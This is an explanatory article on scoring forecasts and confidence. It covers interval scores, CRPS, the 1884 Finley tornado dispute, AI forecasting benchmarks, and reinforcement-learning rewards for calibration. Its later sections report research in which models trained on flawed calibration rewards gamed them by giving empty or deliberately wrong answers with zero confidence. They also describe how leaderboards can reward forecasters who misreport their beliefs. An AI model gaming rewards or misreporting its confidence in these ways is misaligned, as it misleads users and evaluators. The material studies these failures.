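The best range is 100 to 750, with a 5 percent chance above it. It contains 95 percent of the probability instead of 90 because the 40 percent chance of exactly 100 is at its lower end and can't be split. Brehmer and Gneiting warn that this can happen with any quantity that takes separate values, such as a count. A perfect forecaster may then fail a test for exactly 90 percent coverage, but the interval score still compares forecasters correctly.

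The range from 100 to 700 is also an honest answer to a request for a 90 percent range, and the shortest possible, but it scores worse. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for broad classes of beliefs, no score makes the shortest 90 percent range the best report. They prove the same for requests that accept any range with 90 percent probability. So an evaluator who uses the interval score should ask for a range that leaves a 5 percent chance on each side, or models may lose points for a different but honest reading of the question.

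Raw interval scores also depend on the scale of the quantity, so if a benchmark asked about both interest rates and national budgets, the budgets would dominate the average. For positive quantities, evaluators can take logarithms of the true value and both ends of the range before applying the formula. The width then depends on the ratio between the ends. The honest range stays the same because logarithms preserve order.

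*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, illustrates the logarithmic version with 95 percent ranges for a material's thermal conductivity. The true value is 0.70, the logarithms are to base 10, and the multiplier for a miss is 40. The two middle columns below split each range's score into the penalties for width and for missing the true value.

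| Reported range | Charge for width | Charge for missing | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.35 to 1.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 to 1.75 | 0.34 | 2.32 | 2.66 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | 0.04 | 8.62 | 8.66 |

Under coverage, the top two ranges are equally good and the bottom two are equally bad. The interval score is different for all four, and it is worst for the narrow range that misses by a wide margin.

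### Scoring a whole distribution

A range leaves out a lot. From 100 to 750, nobody could guess that the factory's workforce has a 40 percent chance of being exactly 100 and no chance of being 150. A model can instead state a full probability distribution, which evaluators can grade with the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\bigr)^2\, dx$$

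Here $F(x)$ is the stated probability that the quantity is at most $x$, and the term in square brackets is 1 if $x$ is at least the true value $y$ and 0 otherwise. For each $x$, the squared difference is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will the quantity be at most $x$?" The integral adds up these scores over all values of $x$. A lower total is better, and the scoring rule is proper.

If a forecaster puts all the probability on a single number, the score equals the absolute error. In the factory example, the best single number is the median, which has an expected score of 210. Reporting the full belief lowers the expected score to 132.

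### How often models' ranges contain the truth

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Models answer with a range, and both its ends and the reference answer are powers of ten. The main test used 500 questions and small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On average, the ranges that models gave with 99 percent confidence contained the reference answer only about 65 percent of the time.

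Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed coverage. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63 percent when it gave 90 percent ranges, 59 percent for 95 percent ranges and 64 percent for 99 percent ranges. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it draws on only part of its own belief at a time and so misses the extremes. That would explain why coverage levels off, but there could be other explanations. The reference answers are also approximate, so some misses may be errors in the answer key.

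Epstein and colleagues corrected the model's ranges with a simple method called conformal prediction. On 500 separate questions, they measured how far each true answer fell outside the model's range. They then widened all new ranges by an amount large enough to have included about 99 percent of those answers. This brought coverage close to 99 percent and cut the average interval score at that level from about 293 to 119. The method's coverage guarantee requires new questions to resemble the old ones. Because it adds the same margin to every range, the method doesn't improve a model's ability to distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

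Another correction shows why coverage needs to be paired with a second score. Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to different answers, instead of asking it to state a range. At the 90 percent level, this brought coverage much closer to the target, from 63 to 85 percent, but worsened the interval score from 27.9 to 33.3. Both measures improved at the 95 and 99 percent levels.

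QuantSightBench tests forecasts of real events with 1,000 numerical questions that Qin and Andriushchenko took from news articles. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. They asked 11 models for ranges that should contain the answer 90 percent of the time, and let them search about 320,000 news articles. No model reached 90 percent coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1 percent, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4 percent and GPT-5.4 with 75.3 percent. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5 percent. Most models had coverage above 80 percent when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65 percent when it was over 100,000.

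The ranking by coverage differed from the ranking by interval score. GPT-5.1's coverage, 74.6 percent, was slightly lower than GPT-5.4's, but its interval score on the logarithmic scale was clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave relatively wide ranges and still missed 32 percent of the answers. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the 90 percent level out of the request, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75 to 68 percent and its interval score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. A model that hasn't been told how sure to be may reasonably choose a narrower range, so the lower coverage is not evidence of extra overconfidence.

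Overconfidence also varies by subject. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked six models to state full distributions for 178 statistics about pay, company finance and health. They calculated the true values from public or commercial datasets filtered by randomly chosen conditions, so most of the answers were unlikely to appear in training text. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models tended to be overconfident about finance and health but underconfident about pay.

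Renda and colleagues compared each model with a statistical estimate based on five random records from the relevant group, such as five patients. The table gives each model's continuous ranked probability score divided by that of the five-record estimate, so a value below 1 means the model did better.

| Model | Company finance | Health | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
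| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.74 | 19.17 | 10.56 |

Only one of the 18 results is below 1, and only slightly. Renda and colleagues present the score as a measure of calibration, but inaccurate central estimates also worsen it, so these ratios don't isolate overconfidence. Llama 3 8B's results partly reflect unit errors.

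On the health statistics, o4-mini had a hit rate of 74 percent, meaning its central estimate was closer to the truth than the five-record estimate 74 percent of the time. Yet its distributions scored 17 percent worse on average. Counting wins ignores the size of each error, so a model can win most comparisons and still do worse overall because of a few large mistakes.

### Ranges from a faulty simulator

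SciResearch-Eval tests newer models as agents that must measure three thermal properties of a simulated material and give a 95 percent range for each. The agent gets data from one heating experiment, can design up to four more, and can fit the results with a supplied simulator. In some tasks the simulator leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample or heat escaping through its sides. It may then fit the data closely while giving the wrong properties.

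Weston and colleagues ran nine models three times on each of 93 tasks. The table shows results at default settings for the 38 tasks in which the simulator lacked some of the physics and no correct alternative was available. Runs without a submitted answer count as misses in the coverage column.

| Model | Coverage of 95 percent ranges | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 |
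| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 1.39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 1.43 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 1.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 2.07 |

The top two models did not succeed by giving wider ranges. GPT-6 Astra's typical error was about 0.2 percent, against 17 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and its ranges were similar in width or narrower. Astra often heated the sample gently, which reduced the effect of the physics missing from the simulator, and based its answer on data the simulator could reproduce. In one development task with a true conductivity of 0.70, Astra reported 0.68 to 0.72 and Opus reported 0.80 to 1.75.

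Weston and colleagues then gave hints to the three Claude 5.5 models. Telling them that their ranges might be too narrow and should be wider changed neither coverage nor the interval score. Describing Astra's strategy to them improved their interval scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, and the improvement held on new tasks. Coverage rose by only 0 to 7 percentage points because the models narrowed their ranges as their estimates became more accurate, so most of the improvement would not be visible from coverage alone.

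The scores in the table are geometric means across tasks, and averaging a proper score this way can make it improper. With the example ranges for a conductivity of 0.70, a model that scores 0.025 on half its tasks and 8.66 on the other half has a geometric mean of 0.47. This beats a model that always gives an honest but vague range, which scores 0.60. With an ordinary average, the first model scores 4.34 and does much worse than the second. The use of geometric means is unlikely to explain the gap between the top two models and the rest, because the top two also have far higher coverage. But an ordinary average would be safer if developers trained models on the score.

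More reasoning helped some models a great deal. At its second-highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 97 percent coverage and improved its interval score 28-fold. Its typical output also grew from 3,500 to 47,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Claude Sonnet 4.5, Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 showed no detectable improvement in their interval scores at their highest settings.

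## Yes-or-no forecasts marked at the 50 percent line

A forecaster can answer a yes-or-no question with a single probability. Accuracy at a 50 percent cutoff is the share of forecasts that match the outcome after each probability is rounded to "yes" or "no". A probability of exactly 0.5 usually counts as "yes".

Suppose several forecasters predict the same ten events, and nine of the events happen. The table compares their scores.

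| Forecast | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 every time | 10% | 0.258 | 0.71 |
| 0.51 every time | 90% | 0.242 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 every time | 90% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 every time | 90% | 0.100 | infinite |
| 0.95 for the nine that happen, 0.6 for the other | 90% | 0.038 | 0.14 |

Suppose nine of ten events happen. Forecasters who say 0.51, 0.9 or 1 for every event all have 90 percent accuracy, even though always saying 0.51 earns a Brier score barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. A forecaster who gives the event that doesn't happen a lower probability than the others, but still above 0.5, also has 90 percent accuracy and gets no credit for recognizing that it was doubtful. Accuracy changes only when a forecast crosses 0.5. Moving every forecast from 0.49 to 0.51 raises accuracy from 10 to 90 percent but improves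 the Brier score by only 0.016.

Rounding at 50 percent makes sense for someone who must choose whether to act, if a missed event and a false alarm do equal harm. If a missed event does $k$ times as much harm as a false alarm, the right cutoff is $1/(1+k)$, so the cutoff for dangerous events can be far below 50 percent.

### The tornado forecasts of 1884

An early dispute over accuracy concerned tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States from March to May 1884. Twice a day, Finley judged whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. Finley then graded these judgments as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". Murphy pools the results:

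| Forecast | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6 percent of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that Finley would have scored 98.2 percent by forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions.

Finley's warnings lowered his accuracy because only 28 percent of them came true. A warning with less than a 50 percent chance of coming true lowers expected accuracy, even if it is useful. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, Finley's forecasts avoided 28 misses but added 72 false alarms, so they were worth having if a missed tornado was more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false alarm.

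Probabilities would have preserved this information. Suppose Finley had said 28 percent whenever he forecast a tornado and 0.85 percent otherwise, the actual frequencies. His Brier score would have been 0.0153, compared with 0.0179 for always stating the base rate of 1.8 percent. This comparison favors Finley, since nobody knew these frequencies in advance. Accuracy would have been 98.2 percent for both sets of forecasts, because every probability is below 50 percent and so counts as a "no".

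Gilbert and others proposed replacements for accuracy. Gilbert's first measure ignored the quiet days that Finley had called correctly. It divided the 28 successes by the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 0.228. A second version subtracted the successes that random warnings would have produced, about 1.8 of them, and gave 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he raised a false alarm:

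$$\frac{28}{51} - \frac{72}{2752} = 0.523$$

Always saying "no" earns 0 on all three measures, so they don't reward that strategy. But they grade only yes-or-no answers, so they can't reward a forecaster for stating the right probability. Each also has a built-in cutoff, a probability above which it favours saying "yes". Peirce's measure favours a warning whenever the chance of a tornado is above the base rate of 1.8 percent, which would produce many false alarms.

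Finley's district boundaries were also cutoffs, because he counted a tornado forecast as correct only if the tornado's path was clearly inside the district. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen gave partial credit based on how far from the district's centre a tornado struck, and calculated a success rate of 49 percent for Finley's June 1885 forecasts.

### Accuracy in tests of language models

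Questions on forecasting sites also tend to resolve one way more often than the other. In a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasting bots, 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", so a bot that always predicted "no" would have been right two-thirds of the time.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that several papers on AI forecasting report accuracy alongside other measures. They object that accuracy gives no incentive to report honest probabilities and doesn't measure skill on events that are very likely or very unlikely. An earthquake forecaster who can tell a 1 percent risk from a 20 percent risk has valuable knowledge, but accuracy doesn't reward it because both forecasts are below 50 percent and count as "no". Paleka and colleagues would keep accuracy only as a sanity check and recommend reporting at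 least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, because each has weaknesses.

Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from recent news articles. The model had no access to news, and the questions were balanced so that always giving the same answer would score 50 percent. It still reached over 80 percent accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. A 2021 model couldn't have known the outcomes, so the wording of the questions must have given many of them away. News articles mostly report things that happened, and a question made from one can be oddly specific, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55 and 59 percent.

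### When only first place counts

Under a strictly proper score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who only wants to finish first has a different goal, because first place puts a cutoff on the total score. The margin of victory doesn't matter, and second place is worth no more than last. Such a forecaster can therefore benefit from gambling on probabilities they don't believe, even if the contest uses the Brier or log score.

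Paleka and colleagues give the example of an AI system that forecasts the events of 2025 from September 2024. One question is whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. The answer depends partly on who wins the presidential election, as do the answers to many of the other questions. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both possible winners and averages the two, weighted by each candidate's chances. A forecaster who wants to top the leaderboard does better to pick a winner and treat the result as certain, because a correct guess improves all the election-dependent forecasts at once.

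The toy model replaces the election with a hidden toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, each question has a two-thirds chance of resolving "yes"; if tails, a one-third chance. Nobody sees the coin, so the honest forecast for every question is 1/2. One gambler bets on heads and always forecasts 2/3, and another bets on tails and always forecasts 1/3. The table gives the expected log scores per question.

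| Forecast | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but usually finishes second, whichever way the coin lands. The honest forecaster finishes first only if the share of "yes" outcomes falls between about 41.5 and 58.5 percent, which happens about 14 percent of the time with ten questions and about 4 percent with a hundred. Adding questions usually reduces the role of luck, but here it makes the problem worse because one coin toss affects them all. Even so, each gambler's log score is worse than the honest forecaster's by an average of about 0.06 per question. Accuracy would not penalize the gamble, since all three forecasters expect to get half the questions right.

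Contests can reward gambling even when the questions are unrelated. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament with 30 less skilled forecasters and one perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution behind every answer. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2 percent when misreporting the distribution for one question, and 17.3 percent when misreporting two. The benefit from misreporting a single question shrank considerably once the tournament had about ten questions.

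In another of their simulations, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters took the question closest to 50 percent and randomly changed their answer to 0 or 100 percent. They reached the top five more often than any other group. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, behind even the unskilled ones, whose errors sometimes helped them by chance.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning" and also considered how many competitors had made similar predictions. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how much the strategy helped.

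It is unclear whether language models gamble like this, and Paleka and colleagues note that the models' forecasts are often inconsistent from one question to the next. But the gamble need not be deliberate. If a benchmark tests many models with different biases, one may be overconfident in a direction that turns out to be right. That model will then top the ranking, and its score will overstate how well it is likely to do next time.

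The best remedy for AI benchmarks is probably to test over several separate periods, so that no single election affects all the results. For contests with prizes, Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, commented on a forum post by Sempere and Lawsen that the company had tried such lotteries and found them "somewhat helpful". Better scores have to earn enough extra tickets to reward effort, but not so many that forecasters again have an incentive to gamble.

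A small change to the formula can also make a proper score improper. In 2021 Good Judgment Open multiplied a forecaster's average Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime for which the forecaster had a forecast in place. If a question resolved early, its lifetime ended early as well, so the opening days counted for much more. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". A forecaster who says $p$ for the first two weeks and 0 from then on has an expected score of

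$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

This score is lowest when $p$ is about 74 percent, although the honest forecast is 10 percent. Sempere and Lawsen show that weighting by the question's planned length makes the score proper again.

### Live comparisons of people and AI

The most prominent current comparisons use proper scores on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. ForecastBench, which uses the Brier score, takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates others automatically from data such as share prices and conflict statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports no statistically significant difference between superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records, and the best AI systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google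 DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

The evidence fits parity between AI models and superforecasters better than an AI lead. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes parity and reports that AI models haven't equalled superforecasters in the company's client work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, though, and acknowledges its sample is small.

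Accuracy could easily miss a gap like the one in spring 2026, when the best AI system trailed the superforecasters by about 0.017 Brier points, according to the web article *The forecasting gap, in Brier points*. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would lose that much by shifting every probability by 13 percentage points, for example from 70 to 83 percent. Accuracy would stay the same as long as no forecast crossed the 50 percent line.

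Accuracy would also make it hard to tell whether a system adds anything to the market prices it sees. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, compared ForecastBench entrants with the market price they had been given for each question. It found that 442 entrants had scored worse than that price as of August 11, and that none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant that forecasts 95 percent when the price is 80 percent, without good reason, worsens its expected Brier score but has the same accuracy as one that copies the price.

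Metaculus' FutureEval compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Its head-to-head score is a difference in log scores, multiplied by 100. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$100 \ln \frac{\text{probability the bots gave to the outcome}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to the outcome}}$$

A negative average means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series so far:

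| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935), and the change since spring isn't statistically significant either. The big improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten when Wilson ranked people and bots together, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

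A gap like the one in spring could arise even if both teams were equally accurate. If the professionals correctly said 70 percent on every question and the bots said 62.5 percent, the bots would average about −1.24, but the teams' accuracy would be the same. Their accuracy can differ only on questions where their forecasts fall on opposite sides of 50 percent. In spring the teams shared 63 yes-or-no questions, so a handful of such disagreements could have decided the result.

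The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, ranks entrants by total points. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first, people were second and third, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen.

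Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. The FutureEval and ForecastBench results support "equal" better than "beat". The Cup standings are weaker evidence than either, because a Cup has only about fifty questions and many entrants, so luck probably explains much of the leader's success.

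## Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward

Hit rates also serve as training signals. Developers train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard score is a right-or-wrong reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The average reward is the model's accuracy on the training questions, so guessing beats "I don't know" in training for the same reason it does on a test.

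### How the reward changes a model

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, set out the steps of a widely used training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the grader gives each one a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward $m$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

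$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

The result is the response's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in the response if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question about an obscure person's birthday. One is a lucky guess, five give wrong dates and two say "I don't know". The mean reward is 1/8, so the lucky guess has an advantage of about 2.65 and the other seven have about −0.38 each. Training pushes down the two honest abstentions as hard as the false dates. On an easier question that the model gets right seven times out of eight, each correct response has an advantage of about 0.38. The lucky guess therefore gets a push seven times as strong as a correct answer that the model gives reliably. The grader checks only the final answer, so the reward is the same whether the model recalled the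 date in its reasoning or made it up.

If all eight responses are wrong or abstain, every reward is 0 and the model doesn't change. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group of two responses, one that abstains and one that invents an answer. Their advantages are equal, so training doesn't favor the abstention. Under this reward, an abstention never has a positive advantage unless "I don't know" is the reference answer.

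The right-or-wrong reward thus penalizes abstention. Like ordinary test marking, it ignores stated confidence, so it neither rewards nor penalizes a model for stating its confidence honestly.

### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a confidence $p$ along with its answer and subtract the Brier score from the right-or-wrong reward. With $x = 1$ for a correct answer and $x = 0$ for a wrong one, the combined reward is

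$$R = x - (p - x)^2$$

An answer with full confidence gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected value of $x$ is $q$ and the expected Brier score is $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$, as before. The expected reward is therefore

$$q - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

When the model reports its confidence honestly, $p = q$, so the last term is zero and the expected reward is $q^2$. A model that is 70 percent sure of one answer and 20 percent sure of another would therefore have an expected reward of 0.49 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so it does best to give the first answer and report 0.7. Damani and colleagues prove that giving the likeliest answer with honest confidence maximises the expected reward, but their proof doesn't guarantee that training will produce this behaviour.

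The combined reward still gives no reason to abstain. Even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, while an abstention that the grader marks wrong earns at most 0. The model does best to keep guessing but say how unsure it is. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that such rewards amount to a weighted average over rubrics with different error penalties, which connects them to open rubrics.

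### The HotpotQA experiment

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, each of which comes with two paragraphs of necessary evidence and eight irrelevant ones. They cut these ten paragraphs to eight, removing both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to guess or rely on memory. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

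Damani and colleagues trained one copy of the model with the right-or-wrong reward and another with the combined reward. They also tried to get better confidence figures for the first copy without retraining it. They trained a separate full-size model, using either log loss or the Brier score, to predict whether the first copy's answers were correct. They trained a linear probe on the first copy's internal activations, and tried using the average probability it assigned to the words of its answer.

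The tests were 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each with both paragraphs needed to answer it, and six other sets covering facts, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error was measured by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin, so a score of zero is perfect.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
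|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| with second model (log loss) | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| with second model (Brier score) | 63.0% | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.33 |
| with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| with answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

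The combined reward gave the lowest calibration error in both columns, and its accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same as the right-or-wrong reward's.

On HotpotQA, right-or-wrong training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model answered more questions correctly. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model that always claims to be certain and is wrong 37 percent of the time would have the same calibration error.

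On the other tasks accuracy barely changed, so the rise in error from 0.40 to 0.46 reflects higher stated confidence. But the two figures came from different prompts. The untrained model gave its confidence as part of its response, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave its confidence by completing a sentence that Damani and colleagues added after its answer. When they prompted the trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its error on the other tasks was 0.39, about the same as before training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that right-or-wrong training leaves overconfidence in place than that the training increases it.

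The analysis prompt accounts for only a small part of the combined reward's advantage. Without written analysis, the model trained on the combined reward still had a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere.

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward named Laurence C. Smith with 100 percent confidence. The model trained on the combined reward also gave a wrong name, but with 25 percent confidence, and noted that the person was not well known in the field.

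The averages include some poor results for the combined reward. On SimpleQA as a whole, it produced an accuracy of 12 percent and a calibration error of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a much easier test, the model trained with it was right 91 percent of the time but underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.30. The right-or-wrong model had a calibration error of 0.09 there, because it was always nearly certain and nearly all its answers were correct.

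Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. The combined reward lowered calibration error on mathematics tests from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy barely changed, from 72.9 to 72.7 percent. Using a second model to predict whether answers were correct worked equally well on mathematics but worse on other subjects, where its calibration error was 0.27 or 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the combined reward.

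### When a calibration reward pays for wrong answers

The Brier term works only with a large enough reward for correctness. If a developer rewards the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports 70 percent confidence has an expected reward of −0.21. It can get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The next table shows expected rewards for honest confidence when the extra term has the same weight as correctness.

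| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness and Brier | Brier alone | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

Adding the log score to correctness can give a deliberate error a higher expected reward than an uncertain answer. If the model's best answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, its expected reward is $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$, compared with 0 for a deliberate error. The deliberate error has the higher expected reward whenever the best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right.

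Damani and colleagues give a general condition. Let $\lambda$ be the reward for a correct answer and $S(p,x)$ the penalty from a proper score. With honest confidence, a small increase in the chance of being right changes the expected reward at the rate

$$\lambda - \bigl[S(q,1) - S(q,0)\bigr]$$

This must never be negative, or the model can gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be correct. For the Brier score the bracket equals $1 - 2q$, which is never more than 1, so $\lambda = 1$ is enough. For log loss it equals $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so no fixed $\lambda$ is enough unless the stated confidence is kept a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Even then, the log term's weight must be small enough. Doubling the Brier term's weight to $\lambda = 2$ gives a deliberate error a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50 percent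 chance of being correct.

Models learn to exploit these rewards. When Damani and colleagues took a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward and trained it further on the Brier score alone, it began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0 percent and its calibration error to 0.00. Applying the same reward only to the part of the response that discusses and states confidence prevented this, giving an accuracy of 62.0 percent and a calibration error of 0.08.

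The results for the log score were mixed. In a toy game where the model had to predict random draws, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. On HotpotQA it kept answering, and its accuracy was 59.5 percent.

Tan and colleagues found clearer cases on ordinary datasets with Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model. Their results on a similarly altered HotpotQA show accuracy by difficulty:

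| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and log score | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Accuracy falls most, proportionally, on hard questions, where the model's best answer is least likely to be right, as the theory predicts. Some responses said "Unknown" with zero confidence. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both the log score and the doubled Brier term reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another mathematics set, the log score lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points and the doubled Brier term by less than one. A developer could therefore test a flawed reward on one dataset, find no harm, and then see it fail on another.

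### What happens to abstention

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on unanswerable problems, such as one missing a necessary number. Training on ordinary problems reduced refusal rates, in some cases by 80 percent or more. After training, the models said "I don't know" on at most 2 percent of the unanswerable problems that Shi and colleagues had written.

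Replacing 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding only "I don't know" on those, raised refusals on that test to between 73 and 90 percent in three of the models. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reached only 1 percent. The three models also refused far more unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although their training contained only mathematics. Accuracy usually fell by no more than a few percentage points, but on one competition three models lost between 7 and 10 points.

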